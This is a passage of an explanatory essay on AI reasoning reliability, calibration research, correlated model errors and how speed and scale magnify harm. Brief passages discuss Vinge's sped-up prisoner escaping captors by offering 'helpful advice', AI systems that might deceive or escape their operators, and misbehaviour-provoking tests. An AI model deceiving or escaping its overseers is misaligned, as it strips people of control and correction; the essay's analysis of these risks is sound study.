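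*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six open reasoning models, including QwQ, GLM-Z1 and EXAONE-Deep, with non-reasoning models of about the same size from the same families. The reasoning model was better calibrated on every measure in 33 of 36 comparisons. On the trivia questions in TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen was barely more accurate than Qwen2.5, its non-reasoning counterpart (73% against 72%), but its calibration error was 4 points, compared with 13 for Qwen2.5. Qwen2.5 chose a confidence band centred on 85% or 95% for more than four-fifths of the questions.

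The reasoning models' calibration improved gradually as the chain of thought went on. It got much worse when the researchers removed the passages in which a model backtracked or explored alternatives. Telling the models to reason about their own confidence helped only a little. Calibration seems to depend on whether the model considers how its answer could be wrong.

An experiment by Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, appears to suggest the opposite. They gave MMLU questions to seven non-reasoning models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1-8B, Llama 3.2-11B, Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Yi-1.5-9B). When asked to reason step by step, the models assigned a higher internal probability to the option they chose, and the increase was larger when that option was wrong. The calibration error grew in the five open models but shrank slightly in GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

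Michael and colleagues identify a problem with this measure. If the chain of thought already contains "the answer is C", the token C becomes almost certain to follow, whether or not C is right. The token's probability then mostly reflects how likely the model is to repeat its own conclusion. The results from Fu and colleagues therefore don't contradict the studies of stated confidence. But they are a reason not to have software use token probabilities after a chain of thought to decide when an agent should stop and ask.

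How decisive a model's reasoning sounds does not reliably show whether its answer is right. In *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026) rated the decisiveness of each reasoning step from 0 to 1. An 8-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 averaged 0.83 on competition mathematics, where it got 63% of the answers right, and still averaged 0.68 on Humanity's Last Exam, where it got 6% right. In comparisons of matched models, reasoning training did not by itself bring the wording closer to the model's internal confidence.

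### Does longer reasoning help further?

Models that reason may be better calibrated than models that don't, but more reasoning isn't necessarily better. In *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025) varied the thinking budget of one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. They gave it 300 sentences from the UN climate panel's reports and asked which of four confidence labels, from "low" to "very high", the scientists had attached to each.

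Accuracy rose from 41.7% without reasoning to 45.0% with a small reasoning budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. The model overrated the scientists' confidence by 6% without reasoning and by 21% with 384 tokens. The early gain in accuracy was only ten sentences, so it could be noise. More importantly, the model was estimating the scientists' confidence, not its own, so these results are weak evidence about whether longer reasoning makes a model overconfident.

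In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked nine reasoning models to estimate 400 statistics, such as the percentage of Germans who are extremely conscientious, and to give a range for each that they were 95% sure contained the true value. The models were GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, three Claude 4.5 models, two Gemini 3 models and DeepSeek-Reasoner. Their ranges contained the true value only 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its effort setting.

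Higher effort widened the ranges but did not make them significantly more likely to contain the truth. GPT-5.2's median error fell from 71% at low effort to 39% at medium, then barely changed at high. Claude Opus 4.5's stayed at about 23% throughout. These comparisons are imperfect because some models answered fewer questions at low effort. DeepSeek-Reasoner, for example, used up its budget on thinking and gave no usable answer to 89% of them. The models tested are older than GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4, so results for these newer models may differ.

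Web search had opposite effects in the two studies. It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy on the climate labels to 88%, but in a small trial by Hobor and colleagues it increased the median error of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 140% and that of Gemini 3 Pro by 77%. This is probably because the climate reports print the label straight after the sentence, so a search can find the answer directly, while Hobor and colleagues deliberately chose statistics that don't appear in published sources. Further reasoning can do little when neither the model nor the search results contain the missing fact.

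### Why long reasoning can produce inconsistent errors

Models' errors also tend to be less consistent when their chains of thought are longer. Hägele and colleagues, a team led from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, measured "error-incoherence", the share of a model's error that comes from variance. It ranges from 0, where the model fails in the same way every time, to 1, where its failures have no consistent direction.

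The researchers usually ran each task at least 30 times, using Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 models. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, programming problems and questions about AI safety. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning, or with the number of actions in the programming tasks. Hard questions tend to produce longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question. The longer half of the runs was still less consistent than the shorter half, although about equally accurate.

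This doesn't show that extra time makes a model erratic. When Hägele and colleagues deliberately set a larger budget, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly in every model except Sonnet 4. An unusually long chain of reasoning may simply be a sign that the model is not making progress, but they did not test what causes the pattern.

Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall, and their errors on easy questions were more consistent. On the hardest questions, error-incoherence stayed level or rose with model size, though the trend was noisy. Error-incoherence is the share of error that comes from variance, so it can rise even when a model becomes less erratic. If a small model's error is 0.30 from bias and 0.10 from variance, and a larger model's is 0.05 from each, error-incoherence doubles from 25% to 50% even though the variance halves.

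Hägele and colleagues predict that advanced systems' failures on complex tasks will mostly be inconsistent. Their tasks are a weak test of that prediction because almost all had a clearly specified target. They accept that bias could dominate where training rewards the wrong thing. A system could also pursue one wrong goal by different means on different runs, and a measure that compares its individual answers would count some of this as variance.

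Averaging several attempts reduces variance in proportion to their number but leaves bias unchanged. Averaging works for exam questions, but an agent often can't undo the effects of its actions and try again.

### Can more reasoning correct a wrong start?

Averaging won't help if every attempt starts from the same false assumption, and a single longer attempt may not help either. Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025, *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*) took correct solutions to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and removed the sentences that gave away the answer. In one version they also changed the answer by 1 or 10 where it still appeared in the working. They then had the models continue from that text as if it were their own first step.

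DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B reached the right answer 94.8% of the time from the correct version and 28.5% of the time from the altered one. Qwen3-8B did so 71.4% and 37.0% of the time. Qwen3-8B wrote about 8,000 more tokens in either case, so it had plenty of opportunity to find the error. But the effect depends on the kind of flaw. On a separate benchmark of faulty first steps, eight models' performance fell by at most 11.4%.

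*TuringSpace* (2026) found similar behaviour in open models that tried to solve interactive CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Failures typically began with a misreading of the screen. The models later questioned the wrong belief in 89.4% of attempts but abandoned it in only 7.5%, and they often invented evidence for it. These figures appear to cover only failed attempts, so they probably leave out cases where a model corrected itself and succeeded. *PHRBench* (2026) tested 18 models on reasoning that contained a false premise. Larger models corrected the premise more often, but corrections were still fairly rare and did not always lead to the right answer.

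More time helps most when a later step can expose an earlier mistake and the model carries out that step. Multiplying 13 by 745 shows that the product isn't 9677, and running a program's tests can reveal a fault that rereading the code would miss. If the model has misread a screen, it needs to look at the screen again rather than reason further from its first impression. A longer chain of thought can't supply Kalai's birthday, because the date can't be calculated. But the trivia results from Yoon and colleagues suggest that it can lower the model's confidence in a guess, giving it better grounds to answer "I don't know".

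## Are AI systems merely fast at reaching poor conclusions?

People who hold the "merely fast" view point to errors like DeepSeek-V3's three birthdays and conclude that AI systems are no serious danger. Their argument depends on three premises: AI systems reach poor conclusions, running them faster doesn't improve those conclusions, and a poor reasoner is no serious danger. They tend to argue for the first two and assume the third.

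### The case for the view

Speeding up a mind gives it more thoughts but doesn't change the kind of thoughts it can have. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge illustrated this in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) by imagining a dog's mind running at very high speed. He doubted that a thousand years of dog life would add up to any human insight.

Vinge used the dog to distinguish speeding up a mind from improving it, not to reassure readers. His essay predicted superhuman intelligence within 30 years. In the same passage as the dog, he imagined a person locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner could fit a year of thought into about 32 seconds of the captors' time, and Vinge had little doubt that the prisoner would eventually get free by offering "helpful advice". In his view, then, speed alone can be dangerous if the mind is already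 about as good as a human one. The dog example supports the "merely fast" view only if AI systems are more like the dog than the prisoner.

The computer scientist Alan Bundy argues in *Smart Machines Are Not a Threat to Humanity* (Communications of the ACM) that "dumb machines" threaten individual people but not humanity. Bundy wrote before the rise of chatbots, and the examples are programs such as Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion but could only play chess. According to Bundy, AI systems are very strong in narrow areas and have no ability elsewhere. People see a program win at Go, assume it is clever in other ways, and use it for tasks it can't do. For example, a diagnosis program may recommend the wrong treatment for a disease outside its range.

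### How poor are the conclusions?

Bundy expected the areas where machines are dumb to shrink gradually without disappearing. In mathematics they have shrunk quickly. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid motion. For about 90 years, nobody knew whether a flow that starts smoothly can break down, with speeds that grow without limit. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) proves that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating it into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

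The agents produced about 130 billion tokens while working on the problem. If 10,000 of them ran the whole time, each wrote about 41 tokens a second, which is an ordinary pace for a chatbot. A single agent would have needed about a century to write as much. The system was fast mainly because OpenAI ran so many copies at once.

The agents also built on human ideas. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* traces the strategy to Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had combined infinitely many well-behaved solutions into one that breaks down. Their construction needed a badly behaved outside force, but the prize problem requires a smooth one. The agents made the strategy work with a smooth force. Mathematicians usually build on one another's work too, so relying on earlier ideas doesn't make the agents' conclusion poor.

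Test scores have risen just as sharply. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level math problems that can take experts weeks. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro once held the record with 13%, and Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38% for GPT-5.4 Pro. Both scores are from an older version of the test. On the current version, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 97.6%, which corresponds to 40 of the 41 problems that remain secret.

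FrontierMath needed a new version because the experts who wrote it had made mistakes. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes an AI-assisted review that flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the final share with errors at 42%. Of the 50 original problems in Tier 4, Epoch AI corrected 12 and removed 7. Specialists working slowly on their own subject made these errors, so anyone who calls AI systems' conclusions poor has to say what they are comparing them with.

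AI systems still make mistakes in mathematics. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an internal model that reported progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because of a single sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The error broke an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. The Chinese financial news site 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026) reported that OpenAI also revised 14 others. Some of these changes repaired proofs, and others only clarified assumptions or updated a citation.

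Three withdrawals out of 722 papers is 0.4%, but this counts only fatal errors found within a day. Few people could have read more than a handful of the papers by then, so the true rate may be higher. But the three withdrawals came from one mistake, so they are not evidence of three separate failures of reasoning.

Published successes are also weak evidence of how often a system fails. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems the same 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, with a budget of $300 for each. A system had to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them, or 3%. The Navier–Stokes effort used a stronger model, and one OpenAI researcher told Quanta Magazine that the computing cost several million dollars. Most attempts at hard open problems still fail, but a failed attempt in Lean yields no accepted proof, which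 is much safer than a false result that looks true.

The claim that AI systems in 2026 generally reach poor conclusions is therefore wrong. Some systems still do on some tasks, and people often can't tell in advance which ones.

### Errors in unexpected places

GPT-6 Astra's scores are uneven. It solved nearly all of Tier 4 but got 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, even with tools, and 41.4% on AutomationBench, a test of professional work. It set a record on Epoch AI's index of mathematical ability but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

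Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, explain why unevenness is a security problem. People tend to make mistakes at the edges of their knowledge. Someone who gets one calculus question wrong will probably get others wrong, and will often admit to not knowing the subject. Tiredness and distraction also have predictable effects. Institutions have built safeguards around these patterns. For example, casinos rotate dealers, and hospital staff write on the limb that needs surgery. Schneier and Sanders argue that language models' errors come with no sign of ignorance and don't cluster by topic, so a model might be as likely to propose that cabbages eat goats as to get a calculus question wrong.

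Calling AI systems merely fast at reaching poor conclusions somewhat overstates the problem. Some errors have known causes, such as splitting words into tokens, and Chakrabarti found that one false claim makes the next more likely. Models' scores differ by subject, and their internal probabilities help separate right answers from wrong ones. Some models now decline most of the questions they can't answer, although others guess on more than half of them.

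The causes of a model's errors have little to do with what people find difficult, so experience with people is a poor guide to where a model will fail. A manager who watched a new employee solve research problems in mathematics could reasonably stop checking that employee's arithmetic, but doing the same with an AI system could leave a sign error undetected. Bundy saw this risk in programs that could do only one thing, and it may be greater with a model that does many things well.

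### When does speed improve quality?

Schneier and Sanders also suggest using a model's speed to get better answers. A user can ask the same question many times in slightly different words, which would annoy a person, and combine the responses. This works if the right answer comes up more often than any particular wrong one. If right answers are rare, the system needs some way to recognise them.

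Suppose a system has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each try, and the tries are independent. The chance that 500 tries all fail is 0.99<sup>500</sup>, or about 0.7%, so the chance of at least one right answer is about 99.3%. With a perfect checker, which accepts every right answer and rejects every wrong one, a system fast enough to make 500 tries is therefore reliable, even though each try is 99% likely to be wrong.

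Now suppose the checker also passes 1% of wrong answers. On average, 500 tries produce 5 right answers and 495 wrong ones. The checker accepts all 5 right answers and about 5 of the wrong ones. If the system stops at the first answer that passes, it will almost certainly stop within 500 tries, but its answer will be wrong about half the time.

More speed doesn't help. With 50,000 tries, the checker accepts 500 right answers and 495 wrong ones, which is the same mix. If *p* is the chance that a try is right and *f* is the share of wrong answers that the checker passes, then:

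share of accepted answers that are right = *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*f*)

The number of tries does not appear in the formula. The table shows how much depends on the checker when *p* is 1%.

| Wrong answers the checker passes | Right answers accepted in 500 tries | Wrong answers accepted in 500 tries | Wrong, of all accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.1% | 5 | 0.5 | 9% |
| 1% | 5 | 5 | 50% |
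| 10% | 5 | 50 | 91% |
| All (no check) | 5 | 495 | 99% |

Harder problems need better checkers. If the system is right only once in 10,000 tries, and the checker passes 1% of wrong answers, 99% of the accepted answers will be wrong. Vinge's dog is the extreme case, where *p* is zero, so more tries won't help even with a perfect checker.

Real tries aren't independent either. A system that is right once in 100 tries might reliably solve one problem in every 100 and never solve the rest, in which case trying each problem 500 times would achieve no more than trying it once. In Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, 32 runs of GPT-5 solved only one problem that no other run had solved. ChatGPT Agent solved 14 such problems in 16 runs, probably because it was the only model with web search, which gave it a new source of information.

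OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort avoided some of this repetition. The company asked some groups of agents to prove that the flow always stays smooth and others to prove that it can break down. It encouraged the groups to try different approaches and later shared the most useful findings among them. It also gave the agents the system's earlier solution to a related problem in which the fluid has no viscosity, or internal friction.

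The effort also had an excellent checker in Lean, which accepts a proof only if each step follows by fixed logical rules. The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof* points out that anyone can run the check without trusting OpenAI. People still have to confirm that the statement in Lean is the one mathematicians meant to prove. A mistake there would leave every agent trying to prove the wrong thing.

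Machine checking of proofs has only just become practical on a large scale. In *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, Cook (2026) says that writing proofs a machine can verify was excruciatingly tedious until very recently. Human checking has not sped up in the same way. *Math used to be strangely hard for LLMs* (2026) reports Alexander Gerko's complaint that there are too few mathematicians to process even the existing AI results.

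Most decisions outside mathematics have no equivalent of Lean. A bank may wait years to learn whether a borrower repays, and it never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. The bank could ask a second model to check each decision, but that model might make the same mistakes. Asking the same model to review its own work is also risky, because Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models are biased towards answers they have already given. In such cases, the claim that speed adds no quality is roughly right, because speed mostly produces more decisions of the same quality.

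### Is a poor reasoner harmless?

The computer scientist Pedro Domingos agrees that AI systems are stupid and thinks their stupidity is the danger. The University of Washington's computer science department (UW CSE) quotes him as saying that the problem with machines is that "they're too stupid and they've already taken over the world".

Chace writes in *Should AI research be paused?* that people assume GPT-4 is smart because it has read the entire web, and a person who had read that much would be smart. Domingos thinks it is stupid, and worries about AI making bad judgements on who gets a loan and who goes to jail. He is not alarmist about superhuman machines; Chace reports that he opposed a proposed six-month pause in advanced AI development and expects human-level AI in "a hundred years – give or take an order of magnitude".

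Domingos's position is consistent, which shows a gap in the "merely fast" view. Poor conclusions and useless speed are both matters of answer quality, but danger also depends on what the answers control and whether anyone can stop or reverse the result. If a chatbot wrongly tells a curious user that a stranger is a bad credit risk, probably nothing happens. If a bank's software acts on the same mistake, the stranger loses a loan. The reasoning is equally poor in both cases, so its quality can't explain the difference in harm.

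Bundy's article gives a much larger example, the Strategic Defense Initiative, which the US government proposed in 1983 to shoot down Soviet missiles from space. The system would have had only seconds to respond, which left no time for a human decision. Bundy was one of many computer scientists who argued that a false alarm would most likely set off the war the system was supposed to prevent. Early-warning systems had already reacted to a moonrise and to a flock of geese, but a person could stop any retaliation. Bundy accepts that a dumb machine with control of such weapons could threaten humanity.

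The "merely fast" view therefore also depends on the assumption that people either won't give poor reasoners much power or will catch their mistakes in time. That assumption is sometimes reasonable. Companies drop products that fail visibly, and a chatbot that makes up birthdays is unlikely to be given control of a hospital. But Bundy's main complaint is that people overestimate these systems, which is easier to do when a system is good at some tasks and bad at others. A system that fails often and obviously may be less dangerous than one that is usually right, because people will trust the better system with more power.

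A narrower version of the view is more plausible, because some dangers require good reasoning. Vinge's prisoner has to outwit the captors, and a sped-up dog would stay locked in the house. Poor reasoning therefore offers some protection against a system that tries to deceive or escape its operators, although the mathematical results of 2026 make it unwise to rely on this. It doesn't protect against accidents, which can happen whenever a system has the power to act on a wrong answer.

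Domingos proposes making AI smarter so that it judges better. OpenAI's figures partly support this. In a test of computer tasks chosen to provoke misbehaviour, the rate of bad outcomes fell from 22.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 2.4% for GPT-6 Astra. But GPT-6 Astra also reached the "Critical" level in OpenAI's framework for cybersecurity risks, because it can find and exploit unknown flaws in software. A smarter system may make fewer mistakes but be able to do more damage with each one.

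Domingos also expects people to stay in control because solving a problem is hard but "checking the solutions is easy". Checking is easy for a proof in Lean. It was harder for FrontierMath, where experts had vetted the problems and still missed many errors. It may not be easy for a jail sentence, where people may disagree about the right answer. Even an easy check takes time, and a person who needs a minute for each decision can review only 480 in an eight-hour day.

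## How do speed and scale change the harm an error does?

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (*Science*, 1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that a machine does not have to be cleverer than people to get out of their control. Machines already did some tasks much faster than people, so a machine might finish before anyone understood what it was doing. Criticism would then come too late, just as a car may hit a wall before the driver can react. Wiener was answering a common assumption that a machine could do only what its makers had put into it, so its owners could step in whenever they liked.

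Wiener's main illustration was the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, a boy who enchants a broom to carry water and nearly drowns before his master comes home. Wiener added that if the boy had needed to look up the counter-spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before finding it. Another example was a bottle factory with a program to maximise output, whose owner could go bankrupt from unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The factory is slow by a computer's standards, but news of the unsold bottles reaches the owner even more slowly, so the owner wouldn't know to use an off switch in time.

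The broom and the factory both follow instructions that their owners should have worded differently, and Wiener's main advice was to be sure of a machine's purpose before starting it. But his point about slowness applies equally to a system that has the right purpose and makes mistakes.

### How much harm does speed add?

A rough formula helps to separate the effect of speed from other causes of harm. It is only an illustration, not an established law:

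harm = decision rate × error rate × harm per error × correction time × share that cannot be undone

Suppose a clerk makes 20 decisions an hour and gets 5% of them wrong, while an AI system makes 20,000 an hour and gets 1% wrong. If a supervisor first reviews the work after 40 hours, the clerk will have made 40 errors and the system 8,000. If each error costs $100 and a quarter of the errors can't be undone, the lasting harm is $1,000 for the clerk and $200,000 for the system. The system does 200 times the harm with a fifth of the clerk's error rate because it makes decisions 1,000 times as fast. To limit the system to 40 errors, the supervisor would have to stop it within 12 minutes.

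This comparison is between different amounts of work. Making 800,000 decisions in 40 hours would take 1,000 clerks, and at the first clerk's error rate they would make 40,000 errors, five times as many as the system. If the system made only the first clerk's 800 decisions, it would finish in less than two and a half minutes, too quickly for anyone to stop it, but its 8 errors would still do less harm than the clerk's 40.

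| Who decides | Decisions | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| One clerk, 40 hours | 800 | 40 |
| AI system, 40 hours | 800,000 | 8,000 |
| AI system, stopped after 12 minutes | 4,000 | 40 |
| 1,000 clerks, 40 hours | 800,000 | 40,000 |
| AI system, given one clerk's work | 800 | 8 |

Speed adds harm when it leads people to make more decisions or removes the checks between them. Doing a fixed amount of work sooner isn't harmful in itself.

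Speed lowers the cost of each decision, so organizations will probably make more of them. A company that receives 100,000 expense claims a year might have staff check 1,000 of them and, at a 5% error rate, make 50 errors. An AI system with a 1% error rate could check all 100,000 but would make 1,000 errors. The company may still be better off because the system will also find many more false claims, but employees will receive 950 more wrong decisions each year.

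Slow work also gives people time to notice a problem. Suppose all the clerk's errors come from one misunderstanding, which the first complaint clears up after four hours. The clerk has made 4 errors by then and makes no more. The system finished the same 800 decisions before the complaint arrived, so it had already made all 8 of its errors. The system does more harm than the clerk, even though it is more accurate and does no extra work. If the complaint took longer than eight hours, the clerk would do more harm. The comparison therefore depends on how quickly people notice errors, which has nothing to do with the system's speed.

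### How much can go wrong before anyone steps in?

Paul Scharre, an analyst at the Center for a New American Security, studied the harm that failures could cause in weapons that choose their own targets. His 2016 report, *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, defines a system's "damage potential" as the damage it could do after a failure before a person could correct it. This depends on how hazardous the task is, how fast the system works, and how long correction takes. The hazard of the task matters because a faulty car in a crowded street can kill someone in a second, whereas a faulty toaster only burns bread, however long it runs.

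Scharre distinguishes three kinds of human control. A semi-autonomous system stops after each task and waits for approval. A supervised system continues unless someone intervenes, and a fully autonomous system runs with no one able to intervene in time. Supervision can be weaker than it looks. Scharre argues that in a self-driving car at highway speed in dense traffic, a steering wheel gives an inattentive passenger "merely the illusion of control".

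Scharre's comparison of four anti-radar weapons shows how much the type of control matters. All four could use the same sensor and targeting program, so the same fault could make any of them mistake a friendly radar for an enemy one.

- The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a target that a person has chosen. If it hits the wrong one, the operator can stop firing.
- The Harpy, a flying bomb, searches a wide area for more than two and a half hours. It has much longer to find a wrong target, but can hit only one because it destroys itself in the attack.
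- A hypothetical drone that needs approval for each target would carry several missiles, but after one bad strike the operator could refuse the next.
- A hypothetical drone that needs no approval could keep hitting wrong targets until it ran out of missiles.

The two drones could have the same software, speed and weapons. The second is more dangerous only because no human decision comes between its strikes. Similarly, if a person approves each payment an AI agent sends, a fault affects at most a few payments. Without that approval, the agent can keep sending money until the account is empty. A small account balance limits the damage, just as a small supply of missiles does for a drone.

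Scharre also argues that militaries should add up the potential damage from all weapons of one type, because a software flaw in one is probably in the others too. Thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same mistake in the same way, but a fleet of identical weapons could, even if each weapon failed less often than a person.

### What happens when errors come together?

Errors are correlated when one decision is more likely to be wrong if another is. Correlation doesn't change the average number of errors, but it changes how they are spread out. Suppose a system makes 10,000 decisions a day and gets 1% of them wrong, or 100 a day on average. For *n* decisions with an error rate of *p* and a correlation of ρ between any two errors, the standard deviation, a measure of how much the daily number varies, is:

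standard deviation = √[*n* × *p* × (1 − *p*) × (1 + (*n* − 1) × ρ)]

If the errors are independent, the correlation between them, ρ, is zero and the standard deviation is about 10, so almost every day has between 70 and 130 errors. If ρ is 0.1, the standard deviation is about 315. One pattern with roughly this correlation is ten days with no errors followed by a day with 1,100.

A team that can correct 150 errors a day would almost never fall behind if the errors were independent. In the second pattern, it would have nothing to correct for ten days and then need more than a week to clear the backlog. Many of the errors would go uncorrected for longer and so have more time to do harm. However, people are more likely to notice a day when 11% of decisions are wrong than a steady 1%, though they may have stopped checking after ten perfect days.

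Using more decision-makers doesn't remove this risk. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, use a standard result about the average of *N* correlated quantities, each with variance σ² (the square of the standard deviation):

variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ²/*N* + ρσ²

The first term shrinks towards zero as *N* grows, but the second doesn't depend on *N*. In the example above, the daily error rate would still have a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points if the system made a million decisions a day. This is why *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (2026) treats a shared model as a risk that adding more agents cannot reduce.

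Copies of one model tend to make correlated errors because they have the same training and therefore the same gaps. They can all be wrong on the same question even when their answers differ. For example, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates for Kalai's birthday.

### Do different models make different mistakes?

An organisation could try to avoid shared errors by using models from different companies, but it has few major suppliers to choose from. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of insurance for AI agents, puts the combined market share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google at 80% and warns that a flaw at one of them could quickly reach every application built on its models. It also points out that each company maintains several model families, which fail in different ways.

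Even models from different companies often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they chose among the wrong answers at random. On another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often, but so did pairs of accurate models that had neither in common.

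Some wrong options are more tempting than others, which could explain part of this agreement. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an even higher figure, 87%, for legal questions and often attributes the shared errors to a tempting wrong option. A majority vote among 15 models got 84.3% of those questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions, but majority voting doesn't identify which model is right.

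Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much independent information a panel of models provides. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.391. For *k* models with an average correlation of φ, a formula from survey statistics gives the number of independent votes that would carry the same information:

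effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × φ)

For the nine models, this is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding more models with the same average correlation could not raise it above 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, but if their errors were independent, we would expect fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time.

Many of these items were ambiguous, so a model could disagree with the majority for a good reason. But the panel had fewer than three effective votes even on the items where at least 80% of people agreed. People's judgements are correlated too, though less strongly. Kohli estimates ten people would provide about four to six effective votes on the same tasks.

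Models can fail on the same questions even when answers are free-form and there are no tempting options to choose from. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 were wrong on 17 of the 330 problems that every model attempted, or 5.2%, so no method of picking one of their answers could get more than 94.8% right. A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted joint failure on only about 2% of the problems. Pairwise correlations can understate joint failure because models that look fairly independent on most questions can still all fail on the same small set.

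Seventeen problems is a small number, so the true rate for similar problems could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Some of the 17 may also have wrong official answers, as many FrontierMath problems did, so a model's correct answer could have been counted as wrong.

### Is a second model a good check?

Shared errors matter most when one model checks another, because the checker will approve a mistake that it would make itself. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the chance that both accept the same false claim. If their error rates on false claims are *p*₁ and *p*₂, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, then:

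chance that both are wrong = *p*₁*p*₂ + ρ√[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

Suppose the first model accepts 5% of false claims and the second accepts 10%. If their errors are independent, both models accept 0.5% of false claims, so the second catches 90% of the first one's errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept about 2.9%, and the second catches fewer than half of the first one's errors. In the worst case, the second model accepts every false claim the first one accepts, so it catches none of them.

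Gorbett and colleagues tested pairs drawn from 15 open models, reading each model's judgements of true and false claims from its internal activity. Choosing two models from different families reduced the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method of reading the judgements, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share depends on each model's error rate as well as the correlation, so a different but less accurate checker may be no improvement.

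The same formula qualifies the finding that better models make more similar mistakes. If two models are each wrong 20% of the time with a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong on 8.8% of questions. If their successors are each wrong 5% of the time with a correlation of 0.6, both are wrong on 3.1%. Joint errors become rarer even though the correlation doubles, but a larger share of the remaining errors will pass the check.

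### When does a shared model do harm?

Economists and computer scientists call widespread reliance on one algorithm "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with fields of a single crop that one disease can destroy. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that monoculture can make decisions worse even when nothing unusual happens. In their model, two firms choose from the same applicants and hire one person each, in random order. Each firm can rank the applicants itself or use a shared algorithm that is more accurate than either firm.

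If two firms use the same algorithm to rank job applicants, the firm that chooses second gets the next name on a list with the same mistakes. If that firm ranked the applicants itself, its judgement would be less accurate but independent, so it might spot someone the algorithm had underrated. Under two fairly natural conditions, there is always some algorithm, more accurate than the firms' own judgement, that each firm would do best to adopt, even though the two firms would make better hires overall if neither used it. The problem disappears if the algorithm is close to perfect.

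Kim and colleagues used real CVs and job descriptions to simulate a job market in which each firm interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. If 20 firms ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews (0.75²⁰). When the firms used a mixture of language models, about 20% got none. If every firm used the same model for the same job description, the figure would be 75%, because they would all interview the same people.

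Some applicants may be unsuitable for every job, so some of these rejections may be correct. The researchers also ran a fuller simulation in which each firm could hire only one person and each person could accept only one job. When all the firms used the same model, the applicants who found jobs got ones they liked better, because the same people received many offers and could choose among them. But the strongest applicants were less likely to be hired than when firms used the latest models from different companies.

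*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds a limit on the total loss in a hiring market where firms use the same model, and concludes that this monoculture doesn't seem to be a grave risk to overall welfare. Individual applicants can still be seriously harmed. An applicant misjudged by one of 20 independent firms has 19 other chances, but if all 20 firms use the same model, one misjudgement can shut the applicant out of every job. A shared model can therefore increase the harm per error without changing the error rate.

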